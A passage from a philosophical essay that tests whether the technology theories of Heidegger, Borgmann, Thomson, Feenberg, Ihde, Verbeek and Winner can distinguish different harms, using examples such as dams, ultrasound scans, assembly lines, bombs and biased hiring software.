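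Heidegger's own wording suggests a refinement. He says that people should deny devices the right to dominate them and so to "warp, confuse, and lay waste" their nature, and a pacemaker does none of this. Applying this version requires an account of human nature. According to Dreyfus and Spinosa (2003), in *Further Reflections on Heidegger, Technology, and the Everyday*, Heidegger thinks people are by nature "world disclosers", who use equipment and shared practices to open up distinct settings in which they perceive, feel, act and think. A pacemaker does not impair this ability, while a slot machine that keeps a gambler in his seat all night may. This result is sensible, and the refined test would be useful for judging anything habit-forming. But a nuclear missile in its silo does not impair the ability either, and when the missile lands, the damage to that ability is only part of what is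 wrong.

Both versions of the test are about users, who are often not the people who get hurt. A family in the city may be free to switch off its lights, but the villagers under the reservoir can't let go of the dam. One could ask instead whether the people who bear a risk can get away from it. This would distinguish skis from dams, and it is close to what Perrow asks when he decides which risks need government intervention. But that question concerns power and exposure, whereas releasement is an attitude people take to things they use themselves.

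### The stove and the furnace

In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), Borgmann offers a more detailed comparison, between a wood-burning stove and central heating. In the household he describes, the father cut the firewood, the mother built the fire and the children kept the box filled. The cold stove marked the start of the morning, and the family gathered around it when it was warm. A central furnace supplies the warmth by itself.

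| | Wood stove | Central furnace |
|---|---|---|
| What the household gets | Warmth, and a place to gather | Warmth in every room |
| What the household does | Cuts, carries, lights and tends | Sets a thermostat and pays a bill |
| What it can see | Wood, flames, ash | A vent |
| What it learns | Skills, and the demands of the seasons | Very little |

Borgmann calls the furnace a device and the stove a thing. A device supplies a good, which he calls a commodity, easily, safely and everywhere at once. Its machinery moves out of sight. Engineers can replace coal with gas or electricity, and the family may not notice as long as the rooms stay warm. Borgmann calls this pattern the device paradigm and thinks it runs through modern life. For example, a stereo supplies music even if no one in the house can play an instrument, and a frozen dinner supplies a meal that no one there has to cook.

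He contrasts this with focal things, a term he takes from the Latin *focus*, meaning hearth. Focal things, such as a violin or a wilderness, bring people together and require something of them. A focal practice is a regular commitment to such a thing, like cooking and eating together every evening. Dreyfus and Wrathall (2002) included his chapter on the subject in a collection of writings about Heidegger.

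Borgmann's device paradigm can distinguish the stove from the furnace, which enframing can't. Both heat a modern household, and someone deciding between them can learn from Borgmann what the family would lose by choosing the furnace. He accepts furnaces, but wants people to keep focal practices at the centre of their lives and to use devices in support, as a runner uses well-designed shoes. He also credits technology with relieving hunger, disease and cold, and thinks the trouble came when people went on to pursue trivial comforts in the same way. That distinction between relief and trivial comfort is reasonable, but to draw it we have to know who was cold. The device paradigm doesn't supply it, since central heating follows the same pattern in a freezing tenement as in a heated garage.

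A smoke alarm and a landmine show the limits of the paradigm. With an alarm on the ceiling, nobody has to stay awake to watch for fire, and with mines in a field, no soldier has to stand guard. Both keep their machinery out of sight, need no skill from the people they serve, and make some kind of security available around the clock. Both are devices in Borgmann's sense, and neither is the centre of any practice worth having, even though the alarm saves sleeping families and the mine can blow off a child's foot years after the war has ended.

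Borgmann's favourite example can also mislead anyone who cares about injury. The World Health Organization attributes about three million deaths a year to smoke from household fuels. Most of these deaths come from open fires and simple cooking stoves in poor countries, not from iron stoves with good chimneys. Still, a woman who cooks over a smoky fire every day has all the bodily engagement that Borgmann admires, and less of it would be better for her health.

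Borgmann's paradigm is more useful as a prompt to look for hidden victims. If a device hides the work that once came with the good, other people may be doing that work somewhere else. A family warmed by coal, for example, might never think of the miners. But the heating vent looks the same whether the mine is well run or deadly, so someone has to investigate conditions at the mine.

### The highway bridge

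Borgmann treats things and devices as different kinds of equipment. Dreyfus and Spinosa think Heidegger drew this distinction less strictly, and their main evidence is his discussion of a bridge.

In his 1951 lecture *Building Dwelling Thinking*, Heidegger describes how a bridge can gather a world. It brings the banks, the river and the land behind them into relation with one another, with the people who cross, and with whatever they hold sacred. One of his examples is an old stone bridge that lets the harvest wagon pass from the fields to the village. Another is a highway bridge in a network of long-distance traffic that planners have calculated for maximum yield. He counts the highway bridge as a thing that gathers a world too, even though he describes it in almost the same way as the power station on the Rhine, which he criticizes. Thomson cites the passage as evidence that Heidegger could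 see a technological device as more than a resource.

Dreyfus and Spinosa (1997), in *Highway bridges and feasts*, find that Heidegger and Borgmann agree on a good deal. Both think that technological ways of coping could devastate the environment and communal ties. More importantly, both fear that people could lose the ability to open worlds, which they think has defined Westerners since the Greeks. They hope to protect this ability through simple things such as family meals and footbridges. They disagree about technological things. For Borgmann, central heating is so dispersed through the house that nobody can deal with it skilfully, so it can't make people aware of their ability to open worlds. Heidegger, as Dreyfus and Spinosa read him, thinks that people can affirm highway bridges alongside the simple things.

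In their later paper, Dreyfus and Spinosa say that technological things call for particular skills without requiring anyone to have one settled identity. A woman might drive over the highway bridge to work, trade shares on her phone at lunch and play an online game in the evening, without any of this adding up to a way of life. The danger is that she will stop noticing that she opens worlds. But she may also cook for her family on Sundays and sing in a choir, and find that she is a somewhat different person in each setting. She can then recognise the highway as one local world among several. Dreyfus and Spinosa add the condition that people must keep up the skills they need for the other worlds.

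This idea is humane and less nostalgic than Borgmann's example of the stove, but it moves the judgement from the device to the life around it. The same bridge would be acceptable for the woman who sings in a choir and worrying for a colleague who does nothing but drive, trade and play. That may be the right way to think about the loss of meaning, but it makes the criterion even less useful than Borgmann's for judging a particular bridge.

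The Morandi Bridge in Genoa carried a motorway until August 2018, when part of it collapsed and killed 43 people. Before then, it had gathered its local world as well as any other highway bridge. However skilled the people crossing it were at moving between worlds, replacing the corroded cables would have made them safer.

The condition about keeping up other skills also fails to distinguish weapons from other technology. Many of the scientists who built the first atom bombs at Los Alamos hiked, skied, played chamber music and gave dinner parties. By Dreyfus and Spinosa's standard, they seem to have had a good relation to technology, and so would hospital surgeons with similar hobbies.

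Dreyfus and Spinosa would probably say that this was never the danger they had in mind. They hold that the real danger, for Heidegger, is a style of practices that drives out all others, not the destruction of nature or culture. Their position is consistent, but it only partly tells people which technological things to affirm.

### Thomson on bombs, genes and chatbots

Thomson's 2025 book pays much more attention to particular harms. It distinguishes the hazards of several technologies and reports what people have tried to do about each.

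| | Hazards | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Mass killing, human extinction | A broad consensus against using them |
| Gene editing | Unintended changes that children inherit, damage to ecosystems, biological weapons | Bans on editing embryos in some countries |
| Driverless cars | Crashes, hacked sensors, lost jobs | Withdrawal of some operating permits |
| Generative AI | Invented facts, bias, disinformation, lost jobs | Calls for a pause, safety testing by companies |

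Thomson also makes distinctions within a single technology. He separates gene editing that restores normal health from editing that enhances people, though he considers the line blurry. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the embryos of twin girls to protect them from HIV. Thomson objects that He Jiankui worked in secret and without proper review, that doctors had other ways to prevent infection, and that any mistakes could pass to later generations. Thomson has different objections to releasing mosquitoes with a gene for infertility, which might deprive other animals of food and plants of a pollinator.

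Thomson is equally specific about AI. One program for screening job applications gave extra points to candidates who mentioned baseball and took points away from those who mentioned softball. It reproduced sex discrimination in the company records used to train it. Thomson takes harms like this more seriously than predictions of a hostile superintelligence, which he considered far-fetched on the evidence of 2023 and 2024. But he grants that what counts as a mortal danger depends on who is in danger, since a truck driver with no other training could lose a whole way of life to automated vehicles.

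This survey would satisfy most people who asked Thomson to tell harms apart. He classifies the hazards by victim and mechanism, and notes that some are reversible and others aren't. But he gets these distinctions from scientific papers, government reports and many articles in *Wired*. He could have written the whole survey without the concept of enframing, which he introduces only afterwards.

The first similarity Thomson finds among the technologies is that they are hard to control. In 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and other atomic scientists petitioned President Truman to show restraint in using the bomb. In 2023 nearly 35,000 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems. Neither appeal succeeded. Thomson notes that work on nuclear weapons continues, and that experts have very little confidence that nobody will use them again. He sees a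 similar lack of confidence that humanity could pause or control AI development, even if most people agreed that it should.

The comparison has some merit, but it leaves out a difference that matters for the remedy. Governments can prevent nearly all of the killing that nuclear weapons threaten by leaving them in storage, as they have since 1945. The screening program, however, puts softball players at a disadvantage in normal use. An agreement never to use such programs would be one remedy, but the company could also correct the scoring.

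Thomson's second comparison is Heideggerian. He thinks many technological problems, and the urgent demand to fix them, come from the same understanding of things as resources. That understanding produces what he calls the optimization imperative, a drive to get the most for the least. On this view, people who only fix one problem after another are treating symptoms, and new problems will keep appearing.

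The imperative explains some of Thomson's cases well. If students see education as a way to get the best-paid job for the least work, it is rational for them to let a chatbot write their essays. Thomson therefore wants teachers to show students that education can develop their capacities and give them a meaningful life. A ban on chatbots would not change the students' attitude. He also recommends retraining for drivers who lose their jobs, but governments were offering this to redundant workers long before anyone connected it with Heidegger.

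The imperative explains much less about the screening program. Suppose a company replaces the program with one that ignores sport and scores women and men fairly. Both programs sort applicants as a supply of labour, and both exist to get the most for the least. They are equally good examples of enframing, but the original cheats women out of jobs. We need the idea of discrimination to say what is wrong with the original.

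In a note, Thomson admits that concentrating on the deeper source is risky because, as in medicine, the worst symptoms might kill the patient while the doctors look for the cause. He therefore wants people to work on both levels, and says that Heidegger tended to underemphasise the surface. This important concession means that Thomson doesn't make the exclusive claim that only the shared feature matters for the response. It also means that work on the surface has to draw on other concepts.

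The concept of enframing does give a Heideggerian one way to distinguish between technologies. For Heidegger, the greatest danger is that people will permanently lose their ability to disclose worlds, and Thomson suggests that gene editing could literally cause this by rewriting human nature, on purpose or by accident. By this measure, heritable changes to human beings could be worse than a bomb that destroys one city, and much worse than modified corn. But no one has identified a gene for disclosing worlds, so a Heideggerian would have to ask biologists which changes were dangerous. An edit that gave a child cancer but left her nature intact would hardly count as a danger of this kind.

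### Good enough for whom?

Thomson's response to technology is a version of the free relation. He wants people to see things as always having more meaning than anyone can grasp, and to use devices to bring some of that meaning out. People already do this, he says, when they look through a telescope, compose on a synthesizer or use ChatGPT to examine their own technological ambitions. He doesn't claim that this approach will solve every problem.

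Thomson also gives a warning that could serve as a criterion for judging devices. Dreyfus used to tell his students that the danger was that we would become like computers, not that they would become like us. Thomson fears that people will get used to AI stories written on demand, about whatever they like, that are perhaps 70 percent as good as the best novelists' work, and will then expect less of writers and of themselves. He thinks the same worry applies in principle to self-driving cars, which he expects to remain far worse than the best human drivers.

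This worry is reasonable for novels, because a reader who settles for mediocre stories misses what a great writer could have shown her, and nobody else's good book makes up for that. But most people who die in crashes don't die for lack of brilliant driving. A self-driving car much worse than the best drivers would still save lives if it were safer than the drunk, tired and distracted people it replaced. Rejecting it because it falls short of the best drivers would apply a standard suited to art to a question about injury.

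The criteria in this tradition are generally better for identifying lost meaning. Plunkett similarly reads Heidegger as fearing that modern technology keeps people from encountering their own essence and living in the light of it. Such a loss can be a harm even without physical injury. A nursing home might buy a hoist to lift residents out of bed and a chatbot to keep them company. Both would save the staff time, and a safety inspector might find nothing wrong with either. Borgmann and Thomson could explain why the chatbot is more worrying, since it may replace conversations that mattered to the residents, while the hoist only spares the nurses' backs. The manager would still have to find out whether anyone had been talking to the residents before the chatbot arrived.

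## Does Feenberg's own theory separate harms better?

Feenberg's complaint about electricity and atom bombs would be much weaker if his own theory couldn't distinguish them either. He wants a general account of technology that also explains how social choices make one factory or clinic different from another, so he describes technology on two levels. At the first level, primary instrumentalization, people isolate things as useful objects. At the second, secondary instrumentalization, they fit those objects into a natural and social setting. Feenberg lists four moments at each level, and each moment roughly corresponds to one at the other level.

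### The two levels

Decontextualization means taking something out of its original setting. A knife, for example, uses the sharpness of a stone apart from the rest of the stone's role in nature. The matching secondary moment is systematization, in which people combine isolated parts with one another and with their surroundings. For example, wheels, a handle and a container make a wheelbarrow, and paint adapts it to the rain.

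In reduction, people strip a thing down to its useful qualities. A tree trunk that becomes a wheel keeps its roundness but no longer gives shade or shelters animals. Mediation gives the object new ethical and aesthetic qualities. An arrow maker might choose a feather for ritual reasons as well as for flight.

Autonomization means that people who act through technology feel very little of the effect of their actions. A rude remark usually gets a rude reply, but Feenberg's hunter feels only a slight pressure on his shoulder as the rabbit dies. Vocation is the effect that work still has on the worker. For example, someone who hunts for a living acquires a hunter's skills and attitudes.

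Positioning means taking advantage of tendencies that one can't change. Investors do this when they buy at the right moment, and managers do it when they arrange work so that employees follow a plan they wouldn't have chosen. Initiative is what people under such control do for themselves, such as cooperating voluntarily or using a device for something its designers never intended.

Feenberg thinks Heidegger and Habermas saw only the primary level. At that level, decontextualization and reduction correspond roughly to Heidegger's enframing, while autonomization and positioning correspond roughly to the kind of action Habermas finds in markets and administrations.

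In *Critical Constructivism*, a later statement of his position, Feenberg corrects a misunderstanding that he admits he helped cause. He had written that capitalism eliminated secondary instrumentalizations, which suggested that engineers first make a purely technical object and society adds meaning afterwards. He now says that capitalism replaces many traditional secondary instrumentalizations with others, and that the primary and secondary levels are aspects of a single process. For example, before loggers fell a tree and strip its bark, builders' needs and the law have already determined which trees to cut and how wide the boards will be. In 2017 he renamed the levels causal and cultural functionalization.

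The correction affects where critics should look for the source of a harm. On Feenberg's corrected view, someone may have made the harmful choice when writing a device's specification, whereas if the device had started out neutral, critics could blame only how people used it.

### Technical codes and concretization

Feenberg's term for such choices is the technical code, which he defines as the realization of an interest in a technically coherent solution to a problem. Engineers can usually solve a problem in several ways, and efficiency alone rarely determines which one to use. Feenberg thinks the choice often depends on the interests of whoever has power. He also thinks people forget these choices once they become standard practice. A safety standard for car tyres embodies the value of human life, but hardly anyone notices this until manufacturers widely violate the standard.

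Feenberg takes the idea of concretization from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. In a concrete design, one structure serves several functions. A car's metal skin keeps out the weather and reduces air drag, and a well-placed house uses its windows for heating as well as light. Simondon thought technical progress moved toward such designs by itself. Feenberg finds this view too deterministic and asks which people each function serves. He is most interested in designs that satisfy groups who seemed to want opposite things, as the electric car does for commuters and environmentalists.

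A safer version of the press that crushes an operator's hand would also qualify. Some factories fit presses with two buttons, spaced so that the operator has to use both hands. The same control starts the press and keeps the operator's hands out of it, so the owner gets the parts and the worker is protected without anyone having to rely on a warning sign.

### A production line

Deskilling, which Feenberg blames on managers' decisions, shows how harm can enter a design. Suppose skilled fitters in a factory used to build whole pumps. The managers install an assembly line and divide the job into forty steps, so that each worker repeats one step all day. Under a different design, small teams would build and test whole pumps.

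| Pair of moments | Deskilling line | Redesigned factory |
|---|---|---|
| Decontextualization and systematization | Managers separate each movement from the craft and join the movements with a belt | Teams combine the operations at their own stations |
| Reduction and mediation | Only speed at one movement counts | Judgement and knowledge of pumps also count |
| Autonomization and vocation | Managers feel none of the strain, and workers learn little | Workers acquire a trade |
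| Positioning and initiative | The belt sets the pace | Teams plan the work and correct faults |

Dividing the job into steps isn't harmful in itself, since the teams also have to do this. The harm comes from the technical code, when managers choose the design that makes workers cheapest to replace and easiest to control. Following Marx, Feenberg thinks such machines take over knowledge the craftsmen used to have, which also leaves the craftsmen less able to challenge management. He uses the term "operational autonomy" for the managers' freedom to decide without regard to workers or the surrounding community.

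He therefore recommends a design that uses the workers' skill and a process that gives them a say in choosing it. These remedies are far more specific than anything a Heideggerian can derive from enframing. His account also allows for other harms in the same factory. Even a skilled team may lose fingers, while a dull line may be very safe, so the factory could need both the redesign and the two buttons.

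Volvo tried something similar at its Uddevalla plant in Sweden, where small teams built whole cars from the late 1980s. The company closed the plant in 1993, when sales were poor, and researchers have disagreed about how its productivity compared with an ordinary assembly line's. Uddevalla suggests that engineers can design car production around workers' skill. It also supports Feenberg's point about power, because the teams could organise their own work but couldn't keep the plant open.

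### Teletel and the ALS group

Feenberg uses computer networks to test his theory against Borgmann's device paradigm. Borgmann argued in 1992 that people who communicate by computer become disposable experiences for one another, which they can turn on and off like water from a tap. He thought these people lost depth, attention and a sense of place.

Feenberg's first answer is the history of Teletel, the French network that people used through home terminals called Minitels. Its engineers intended it to distribute information. Users soon began sending one another messages, and in Feenberg's words it became "the world's first and largest electronic singles bar". Designers later built this use into the system. Users had to introduce human contact into a network meant for data, so computers didn't take over that contact and make it shallower in the way Borgmann's criticism suggests.

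His second answer is an online discussion group for people affected by ALS, a fatal disease that gradually paralyses the body. When he studied the group in 1995, about 500 patients and carers were reading it and a few dozen were writing. They discussed dependency and dying, and talked frankly about sexual desire and the obstacles to satisfying it. Feenberg suggests that they found it easier to be this frank when writing to people they knew only through the computer. The members also drew up a list of priorities and presented it to the American ALS society.

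The group is a good counterexample to the claim that computer networks always weaken human contact. It also shows why it matters who is using a device. A healthy student who goes online may be avoiding the people next door, whereas a paralysed patient may have no other way to meet anyone with the same illness.

But the ALS support group is limited as evidence about online contact in general, because ALS patients have unusually strong reasons to value such contact and those who disliked the group presumably stopped reading. Borgmann could accept everything Feenberg says about these patients and still be right about most users. To find out, researchers would have to compare many kinds of users with similar people who stayed offline. Feenberg makes a fair point against Borgmann when he says that critics compare face-to-face conversation at its best with online conversation at its worst, but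 by choosing a support group for dying people, he risks the opposite mistake of judging online conversation by its best examples.

Feenberg has since become gloomier about the internet. In *Critical Constructivism*, he says a few large corporations now control much of it and design their platforms to harvest personal data. His theory can explain both his earlier, more favorable view and his later criticism, because different people controlled the design in each period. Borgmann would have more trouble explaining why the same kind of device helped people in 1995 and exploited them later.

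### Stump and the leftover essence

In *Socially constructed technology*, David Stump (2000) agrees with Feenberg that constructivist studies refute essentialism. But he thinks Feenberg wants to reject essentialism while keeping its general framework. Stump finds the general categories problematic, and argues that philosophers can analyse modernity and defend claims about social justice without them.

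Feenberg replies in *Constructivism and technology critique* that he takes much less from essentialism and constructivism than Stump assumes. From essentialism he keeps mainly an analysis of the basic technical relation to reality, and from constructivism the methods for studying how people realize that relation in actual devices. He doesn't regard the basic relation as a complete essence that existed before history. In *Technical politics*, a sympathetic study, Kirkpatrick (2020) refers to Feenberg's idea of a "historical essence" but warns that such an ambitious synthesis risks forcing together ideas that don't fit.

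Feenberg's reply answers the charge of inconsistency. Similarly, a linguist can hold that every language has a grammar and still study how each grammar changed. It is less clear what the general categories add. The four primary moments apply to a hospital ventilator, a press and a bomb alike, so they can't distinguish the harms these cause.

Feenberg's list is more useful as a guide to what designers may have overlooked. Planners who reduce a valley to a basin for water are likely to neglect the people who live there, and someone familiar with the list would know to ask about them. But the list only helps identify harms that result from neglect.

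The list can also lead people to expect a particular culprit. Kochan (2006), in *Feenberg and STS*, discusses Feenberg's view of the *Challenger* disaster. The night before the 1986 launch, Robert Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, feared that cold weather would affect their rubber seals, but couldn't support this with the usual data. Feenberg suggests that NASA demanded numbers mainly to keep to its schedule. Kochan sides with the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, who found that the engineers applied their normal standards of evidence and that no participant objected when asked for final comments.

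If Feenberg is right, NASA needed to protect its engineers from its managers, whereas Kochan's account implies that it needed to be more honest about how uncertain engineering knowledge is. Kochan's argument is stronger, since Feenberg admitted that he hadn't studied the case independently. A theory that leads people to suspect the powerful will often be right, but anyone applying it still has to check what each group did in the particular case.

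### Doppelt and the missing standard

In *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, Gerald Doppelt accepts that Feenberg has shown how interests influence design. But he thinks Feenberg lacks an ethical standard for deciding which interests should prevail. Suppose office workers win equipment that is slightly safer or more pleasant to use, and as a result other people lose their jobs or millions of consumers lose a basic service. The workers have gained power over technology, but it isn't obvious that the change was good or even democratic.

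Doppelt proposes equality as the standard. He agrees with Feenberg that campaigners for wheelchair ramps democratized technology, but says this was because they gained the same access to public life as other citizens. Teletel users also changed a design, but Doppelt regards that as ordinary market behaviour, in which customers found a new use for a product and the seller profited. He adds that Feenberg neglects property rights. Many people think a factory's owner may refuse a redesign simply because they own the factory.

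In his reply to Doppelt, Feenberg says that companies rarely defend themselves by property rights alone. They usually also claim that their decisions are efficient, and governments often regulate them anyway when public health is at stake. Feenberg takes his ethical standard from what he calls the humanistic tradition, which values the full development of human capacities. He draws its content from history, including the democratic revolutions, the abolition of slavery and universal education. He thinks people who belong to this tradition can easily reject racism and Nazism.

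Like Marcuse's affirmation of life, this standard separates the farm from the camp. It helps much less with Doppelt's office workers, because both groups stand to lose something they need for a full life. Feenberg admits that such cases require judgement, and points out that political philosophers' standards have no absolute foundations either. But Doppelt wanted a way to decide between the two groups, not an absolute foundation.

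Feenberg's standard is also hard to use for ranking harms. Nineteenth-century coal hewers were skilled men who often set their own pace, and many died underground. Work in a modern warehouse may be safer but much duller. Death ends all of a person's capacities, so it is worse than boredom for that person. But comparing a few deaths with thousands of stunted working lives requires knowing how much each counts, and Feenberg doesn't say.

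Doppelt's standard has the opposite weakness. It explains why the lack of a ramp wrongs a wheelchair user, but it would not explain what is wrong with a nuclear strike that treated everyone in a city equally. Feenberg has a point that modern technology can take control away from majorities as well as minorities.

### When the public decides

Democratic control won't necessarily reduce harm. Unions in Germany and Scandinavia gained some power over workplace technology, but according to Doppelt, Feenberg was disappointed that this produced "no major changes in technical codes". The public can also demand changes that make matters worse. Feenberg himself mentions the movement against vaccination.

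Feenberg defends democratic control on two grounds. He argues that historical experience gives people good reason to prefer democracy to dictatorship, and he extends this preference to technology. He also thinks the public's successes are easy to overlook. When environmental campaigners force a change in factory design, the new design becomes normal engineering and people forget who demanded it, while the anti-vaccination movement stays in the news.

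Feenberg's best example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. Residents noticed the colour and smell of their tap water, and a scientist who helped them found lead in it. Feenberg wants people who notice a problem to work with experts, not replace them, so that the experts can identify its cause and translate the complaint into a technical specification. Flint also supports his suspicion of control from above, because a state-appointed manager was running the city when it switched its water supply to the local river in 2014.

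Nuclear power is a harder case. Feenberg counts public struggles over it as one sign that people can change the course of technology. After decades of protest, Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The decision was democratic, and Perrow would have approved of it. But Germany almost certainly burned more coal than it would have with the reactors running, and coal smoke kills people. Whether the closures reduced harm depends on how one weighs those deaths against the chance of a nuclear catastrophe.

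Feenberg is right that the people affected should have a say in a choice like that, since experts have no special authority over how much risk others should accept. But those people would still have to work out which risk is worse.

### Electricity and atom bombs again

The technical code gives Feenberg a way to separate the power grid from the atom bomb, the two examples he used against Heidegger. Anyone who applies the concept has to ask what a design is for and whom it serves, and the answers here are very different. The grid realizes an interest in supplying people with electricity, while the bomb realizes a government's interest in being able to destroy a city.

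The humanistic tradition also gives Feenberg a reason to condemn using the bomb. The tradition doesn't settle whether governments should keep bombs to deter one another, because that depends partly on whether deterrence works.

His remedies are less suitable for weapons. Engineers can make a bomb less likely to explode by accident, and since the 1960s American engineers have fitted many nuclear weapons with coded locks against unauthorised use. These improvements address harms that the bomb's owners also want to prevent. But the people in the target city need protection from the bomb when it works as intended. The electric car combines the interests of commuters and environmentalists, but no design could combine these people's interest in living with the attacker's interest in killing them. They also usually live in another country, so they can't vote against the weapon or sue the people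 who built it.

Feenberg says the public almost always intervenes after a technology is already in use. That may be soon enough to fix a bad production line, but it is too late for a nuclear war. It was soon enough to deal with another of the bomb's harms, the radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. In the 1950s, many people who had never been anyone's target protested against the fallout. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, but they moved their tests underground and kept building bombs.

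## Should philosophers study technologies one at a time?

Feenberg kept a general theory of technology and added case studies to it. Other philosophers started with the cases, a shift that Hans Achterhuis named the empirical turn. Its best-known representatives are Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek.

Ihde calls his approach postphenomenology. It combines phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience, with the idea, taken from pragmatism, that what a device is depends on how people use it. Zwier, Blok and Lemmens (2016), in *Phenomenology and the Empirical Turn*, explain the approach with his example of chopping wood. A skilled woodchopper attends to the log and hardly notices the axe, or even himself. The axe is part of how he deals with the log, so a list of the axe's weight, length and colour would leave out most of what it does for him. Ihde and Verbeek agree with Heidegger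 that technology changes how the world appears to people, but they deny that all technologies change it in the same way.

### One analysis for everything

Ihde dedicated a book to Heidegger's memory in 1979 and later regretted it. Ginev (2011), in a review of Ihde's *Heidegger's Technologies* (2010), quotes Ihde's two reasons. Heidegger had compared farming with the gas chambers, and for him "every technology ended up with exactly the same output or analysis". Ihde makes the second complaint in a chapter of *Heidegger's Technologies* called "One Size Fits All".

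Ihde's favourite counterexample is musical instruments. When flutes acquired mechanical keys, the critic Heinrich Grenser complained that players could no longer make a vibrato or correct a note by moving their fingers over the holes. Heidegger had a similar complaint about the typewriter, which also puts a mechanism between the hand and the result. But the keys gave flautists cleaner notes and let them play faster, and Ihde thinks anyone can hear that a piano is more expressive than a harp.

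Ginev doubts that critics can refute Heidegger by listing technologies that don't fit his description. He is right, because enframing is a way of treating things as stock, not a class of technologies, and a concert agency might well treat both its pianos and its pianists that way. But Ihde can accept this and still object that Heidegger describes every technology in the same way. Even if that description is correct, it can't distinguish one technology's harms from another's, just as a medical test that is correctly positive for everyone in a town can't help doctors decide whom to treat first.

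Ihde does find Heidegger perceptive about gigantic industrial technology. Perhaps enframing describes dams and power grids well but flutes badly. A Heideggerian could accept this only by giving up the claim that enframing is the essence of modern technology as a whole.

### Working backwards from the device

In *What Things Do*, Verbeek (2005) objects to the direction of Heidegger's explanation. Kant asked what must be true for knowledge to be possible. Verbeek thinks Heidegger asked a similar question about technology, then treated the answer as a description of the devices themselves. Verbeek calls this mistake transcendentalism. He accepts that the question has produced many insights, and objects only when philosophers ask nothing else.

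In his review of *What Things Do*, Borgmann quotes Verbeek's reading of Heidegger's Rhine example. According to Verbeek, Heidegger thinks the river already counted as standing-reserve and that this led to the power plant being built, rather than that the plant turned the river into standing-reserve.

Building hydroelectric plants may change how people see rivers, or people may build the plants because they already see rivers as sources of power. The difference matters to anyone who wants to protect a river. In the first case, stopping a plant may preserve another way of seeing that river, while in the second, the engineers may just build in the next valley. Both probably happen, since surveyors usually measure a river's power before anyone dams it, and children who grow up beside a reservoir may never think of the water as anything but a supply.

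Verbeek's own method is clearer in his discussion of the microwave oven, which draws on a study by Cynthia Cockburn and Susan Ormrod. Shops first sold it mainly to men, as a gadget, next to the video recorders. When that market was full, manufacturers turned to women, whom they assumed to be less technically minded, and replaced the complicated controls with simple buttons showing pictures of food. Verbeek adds that the oven makes it easy to heat a frozen meal for one person, which encourages people to eat alone.

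These two harms are different, though neither is very serious. The manufacturer could remove the insult to women by changing the buttons and the advertising, but the family would still have to decide to eat together. Someone who said only that the oven expresses a technological way of thinking would miss both harms.

Li and Hu (2025), in *Heidegger on Freedom and Technology*, accept that Heidegger traces technologies back to the conditions that make them possible, but reply that these conditions open up possibilities as well as limiting them. People need some background understanding before they can use an oven, and this understanding leaves them free to use the oven in different ways. This is a fair answer to the charge that Heidegger makes people helpless, but it doesn't help distinguish the oven's picture buttons from the controls they replaced, because the same background lies behind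 both.

### The ultrasound scan

Verbeek's best-known case is obstetric ultrasound, which he analysed in a 2008 article and again in *Moralizing Technology* (2011). A scanner sends sound waves into a pregnant woman's body and makes a picture from the echoes. Verbeek argues that, besides showing the fetus, the scan changes what the fetus is for its parents and what they are in relation to it.

The picture shows the fetus apart from the woman's body and often much larger than life. The fetus therefore looks like a separate individual, and the woman starts to look like its environment, which might be good or bad for it. Medical staff also measure the fetus and compare it with norms, for example by measuring the fluid at the back of its neck to estimate the chance of Down's syndrome. The fetus then appears as a possible patient, and its parents as people who may have to decide whether it will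 be born. Parents who refuse the scan have also made a decision, which they may have to defend.

These effects can work against each other. Parents who have seen a face and a beating heart may find an abortion harder to contemplate, while a worrying measurement may lead them to consider one. The scan can bring the father closer to the pregnancy, but it can also lead people to give less weight to the woman's own sense of how it is going. A philosopher who asked only whether ultrasound leads people to treat the fetus as a resource would probably miss most of these effects.

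Verbeek's description helps separate several harms. A false alarm can frighten parents for weeks. It may also lead to amniocentesis, in which a doctor takes fluid from the womb with a needle, at a small risk of miscarriage. Parents may also feel pressed into a choice they never wanted, regardless of any medical risk. These harms have different remedies. Blood tests that clinics introduced from 2011 spare many women amniocentesis, but because the tests are so easy to take, more parents may have to choose.

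Verbeek's analysis doesn't show how common the effects are. Borgmann notes that Verbeek calls the CD player engaging because people can listen intently to Bach on it, and asks whether they do. In a passage Borgmann quotes, Verbeek admits that philosophical analysis can't establish which relations between people and products will actually arise. Someone would have to ask parents in actual clinics to find out. Verbeek's work helps in choosing the questions, but it doesn't show a health service which of the harms is worst.

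Verbeek's method also starts with the people directly involved in using a technology. Kaplan (2009), in *What Things Still Don't Do*, complains that Verbeek neither analyses the material conditions in which things are produced nor criticises the social and political setting of their design and use. A study of what the scan means to parents leaves out a worker who loses a finger assembling the scanner. Ihde, too, often seemed hesitant to turn his insights into explicit criticism of technological trends, according to *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* (2024). Some postphenomenologists have since tried to add political criticism by borrowing from Feenberg.

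### Smaller essences

Ihde holds that a technology can be several things, depending on where people use it, and he calls this multistability. In New Guinea, for example, local people wore empty sardine cans left behind by gold prospectors as head ornaments. But some objects are much less flexible than a sardine can. A live artillery shell was too dangerous to use at home, although many families kept flowers in empty brass shell cases after the First World War.

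The American political theorist Langdon Winner had already allowed for this difference. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* he distinguishes technologies that people can arrange in politically different ways from technologies that are political by nature.

One of Winner's examples of a flexible technology is a tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed. It cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could afford it. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Winner doesn't think anyone plotted this. But the university could have put its research money into machines for small farms, and the state could have helped the pickers.

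Winner's example of an inherently political technology is the atom bomb. Because it is so lethal, he argues, whoever owns one must keep it under a strict and centralised chain of command. A country can't manage its bombs by open debate, though it might hope to confine this arrangement to the military. Winner also describes a weaker relation, in which a technology is strongly compatible with a certain politics without requiring it. Advocates of solar power, for instance, argued that it suits a decentralised and democratic society better than nuclear power does.

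This is essentialism about a kind of technology rather than technology as a whole. Since only some kinds have fixed political properties, Winner's theory distinguishes the bomb from the harvester, and the distinction affects the remedy. People can ask for a different harvester, or for different rules about who benefits from it. With the bomb, the main question is whether to have it at all. Feenberg's theory works best where a redesign is possible, so Winner's is a useful addition.

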